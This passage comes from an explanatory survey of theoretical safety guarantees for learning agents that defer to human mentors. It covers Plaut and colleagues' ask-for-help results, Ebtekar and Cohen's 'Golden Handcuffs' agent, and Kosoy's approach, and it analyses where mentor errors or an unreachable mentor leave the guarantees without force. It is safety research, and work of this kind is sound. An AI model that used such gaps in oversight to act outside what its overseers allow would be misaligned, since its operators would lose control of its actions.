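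Plaut and colleagues first prove a negative result. Without further assumptions, an agent that asks the mentor on a vanishing share of steps is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe in the worst case, even if the mentor never would. They then prove a positive result for an agent that knows a class of policies that includes the mentor's, provided the class is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting without catastrophes. The class must have either a finite Littlestone dimension, which limits the number of mistakes an adversary can force on a learner, or a finite VC dimension, which is a weaker limit on its complexity. In the second case, the situations must also contain enough randomness. Under these conditions, both the agent's extra risk compared with the mentor and its rate of asking go to zero as the number of steps grows.

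The algorithm mostly follows a standard learning method and asks the mentor when a situation is unfamiliar. The longer the horizon, the more familiar a situation must be for the agent to act without asking. If L = 0.1 and the agent reuses the mentor's answers from similar situations for 10,000 steps, the average distance to those situations must be below 0.00001 to keep the total added risk below 1%.

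In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the result from avoiding catastrophe to earning reward, in environments with infinitely many states and no resets. They show that any algorithm guaranteed to avoid catastrophe in the 2024 sense also earns nearly as much reward as the mentor. Both the total shortfall in reward and the number of queries grow more slowly than T.

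Their comparison is stricter than Cohen and Hutter's because the mentor and the agent start from the same state and each follow their own path, so an agent that falls into a trap loses the comparison. However, their agent only matches the mentor, while Kosoy's approaches the optimum.

The shortfall is of order T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where n is the number of dimensions of the state. Halving the average shortfall per step takes 16 times as many steps with one dimension and about four million times as many with ten. A camera image has thousands of dimensions, so the result is useful only if a few features capture what matters about a situation.

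### Golden handcuffs

*Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents* (Ebtekar and Cohen, 2026) returns to the very general 2020 setting with a simpler agent. It maximises ordinary expected value, rather than the worst case over a set of top models. Its models allow rewards as low as −L, although the real rewards lie between 0 and 1. Once the agent has learned to expect high rewards, it has little to gain from trying something new and, according to its models, could lose a great deal.

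Suppose L is 1,000, a familiar plan is worth 0.8, and a new plan is worth 0.95 unless it leads to −L forever. The agent then rejects the new plan if it thinks the bad outcome has more than about a 1 in 6,700 chance. The agent is therefore cautious because the imagined loss is large, and L takes over the role of β.

If the agent's expected value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes the next step. At step t, the agent also starts a longer period of mentor control with probability t^(−1/3), in which one of several mentors, chosen at random, acts for ln t / (6(1 − γ)) steps. These longer periods ensure that the agent learns what each mentor's policy is worth over a long stretch.

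Ebtekar and Cohen prove that the agent's prospects are at least close to those of its best mentor on all but about T^(2/3) of the first T steps, and that no sufficiently simple event happens for the first time through the agent's own choice. They note that the 2020 agent's guarantees include no rates, cover only one mentor, and have a looser safety bound that depends on the complexity of the environment.

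The mentors' share of steps goes to zero, but slowly. With γ = 0.99, the random periods alone give mentors about 70% of the steps around step one million, 26% around step one billion and 4% around step one trillion. A larger L makes the agent more cautious but also weakens the performance bound, which contains a term that grows with L². With L = 1,000, two equally likely mentors and a prior weight of e⁻¹⁰ on the truth, the bound guarantees nothing until about 4 × 10²⁴ steps. As with the earlier bounds, the agent might do far better in practice.

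### Mentors who make mistakes

None of these guarantees requires a perfect mentor, but a bad action by the mentor affects each one differently. In the table, "sublinear" means the number of queries grows more slowly than the number of steps.

| Agent | Performance benchmark | Mentor's involvement | Effect of a bad action by the mentor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cohen and Hutter | The mentor, from the agent's current history | Probability of asking goes to 0, with no rate | Sets a precedent that the agent may follow |
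| Cohen and colleagues | The mentor's behaviour | Sum of cubed probabilities is finite | Becomes part of what the agent imitates |
| Kosoy | The best policy | Grows as (1 − γ)^(−1/4) | Entering a trap breaks the safety test |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2024 | The mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe | Sublinear | The agent may copy it in similar situations |
| Plaut and colleagues, 2025 | The mentor's total reward from the same start | Sublinear | The agent may copy it in similar situations |
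| Ebtekar and Cohen | The best mentor, from the agent's current history | Random periods take about T^(2/3) · ln T steps | Sets a precedent that the agent may follow |

A weak mentor mainly lowers the standard of performance for the 2020 agent. The agent still learns to do at least as well as the mentor, but it isn't guaranteed to find good actions the mentor never takes. The proof that queries vanish doesn't depend on the mentor's quality. A weak mentor may even get fewer queries, because a low sampled value rarely exceeds the pessimistic value.

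Mentor errors do more damage to safety. The theorem allows the mentor to cause E, and if the mentor makes a catastrophic slip once in a thousand queries, the chance of at least one slip in 500 queries is 39%. Even a survivable slip can permanently weaken the guarantee. If E happens and the rewards continue as before, the agent has disproved the twin, and the theorem no longer rules out the agent causing E again. If E had lowered the reward, the agent would learn from experience to avoid it. The danger is therefore greatest for harms that don't affect the reward, which are also the harms for which an agent most needs the theorem.

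Kosoy's agent tolerates a mentor who is usually mediocre but not one who is very occasionally disastrous. It treats any action the mentor has a positive probability of taking as safe. If a person enters a trap once in a thousand visits to some state, a hypothesis that describes this person accurately gives the fatal action a probability of 0.001, so the agent treats that action as safe. Requiring a minimum probability, such as 5%, would filter out rare slips, but it would also exclude the best action wherever the mentor seldom takes it, and Kosoy's proof doesn't cover this stricter test.

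In Ebtekar and Cohen's framework, the agent's performance benchmark is the best mentor with a reasonable chance of selection, so adding a mentor can only raise it. But each added mentor can also weaken the safety guarantee, and never strengthens it, because the guarantee covers only events that every mentor avoids. If an operator adds a brilliant but reckless mentor to a careful one, the agent must eventually match the new mentor's reward, but it may also follow any precedent that mentor sets.

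All of these agents also depend on a mentor who answers in time. When the 2020 agent's pessimistic value is zero, it has to ask the mentor, and if the mentor is asleep or the connection fails, the proof doesn't cover any other action. SPIBB doesn't have this problem, because it can copy the baseline's recorded probabilities without contacting anyone. A designer could give the agent a fixed emergency action, such as stopping the car, but that action has to be safe in every state where the agent might need it.
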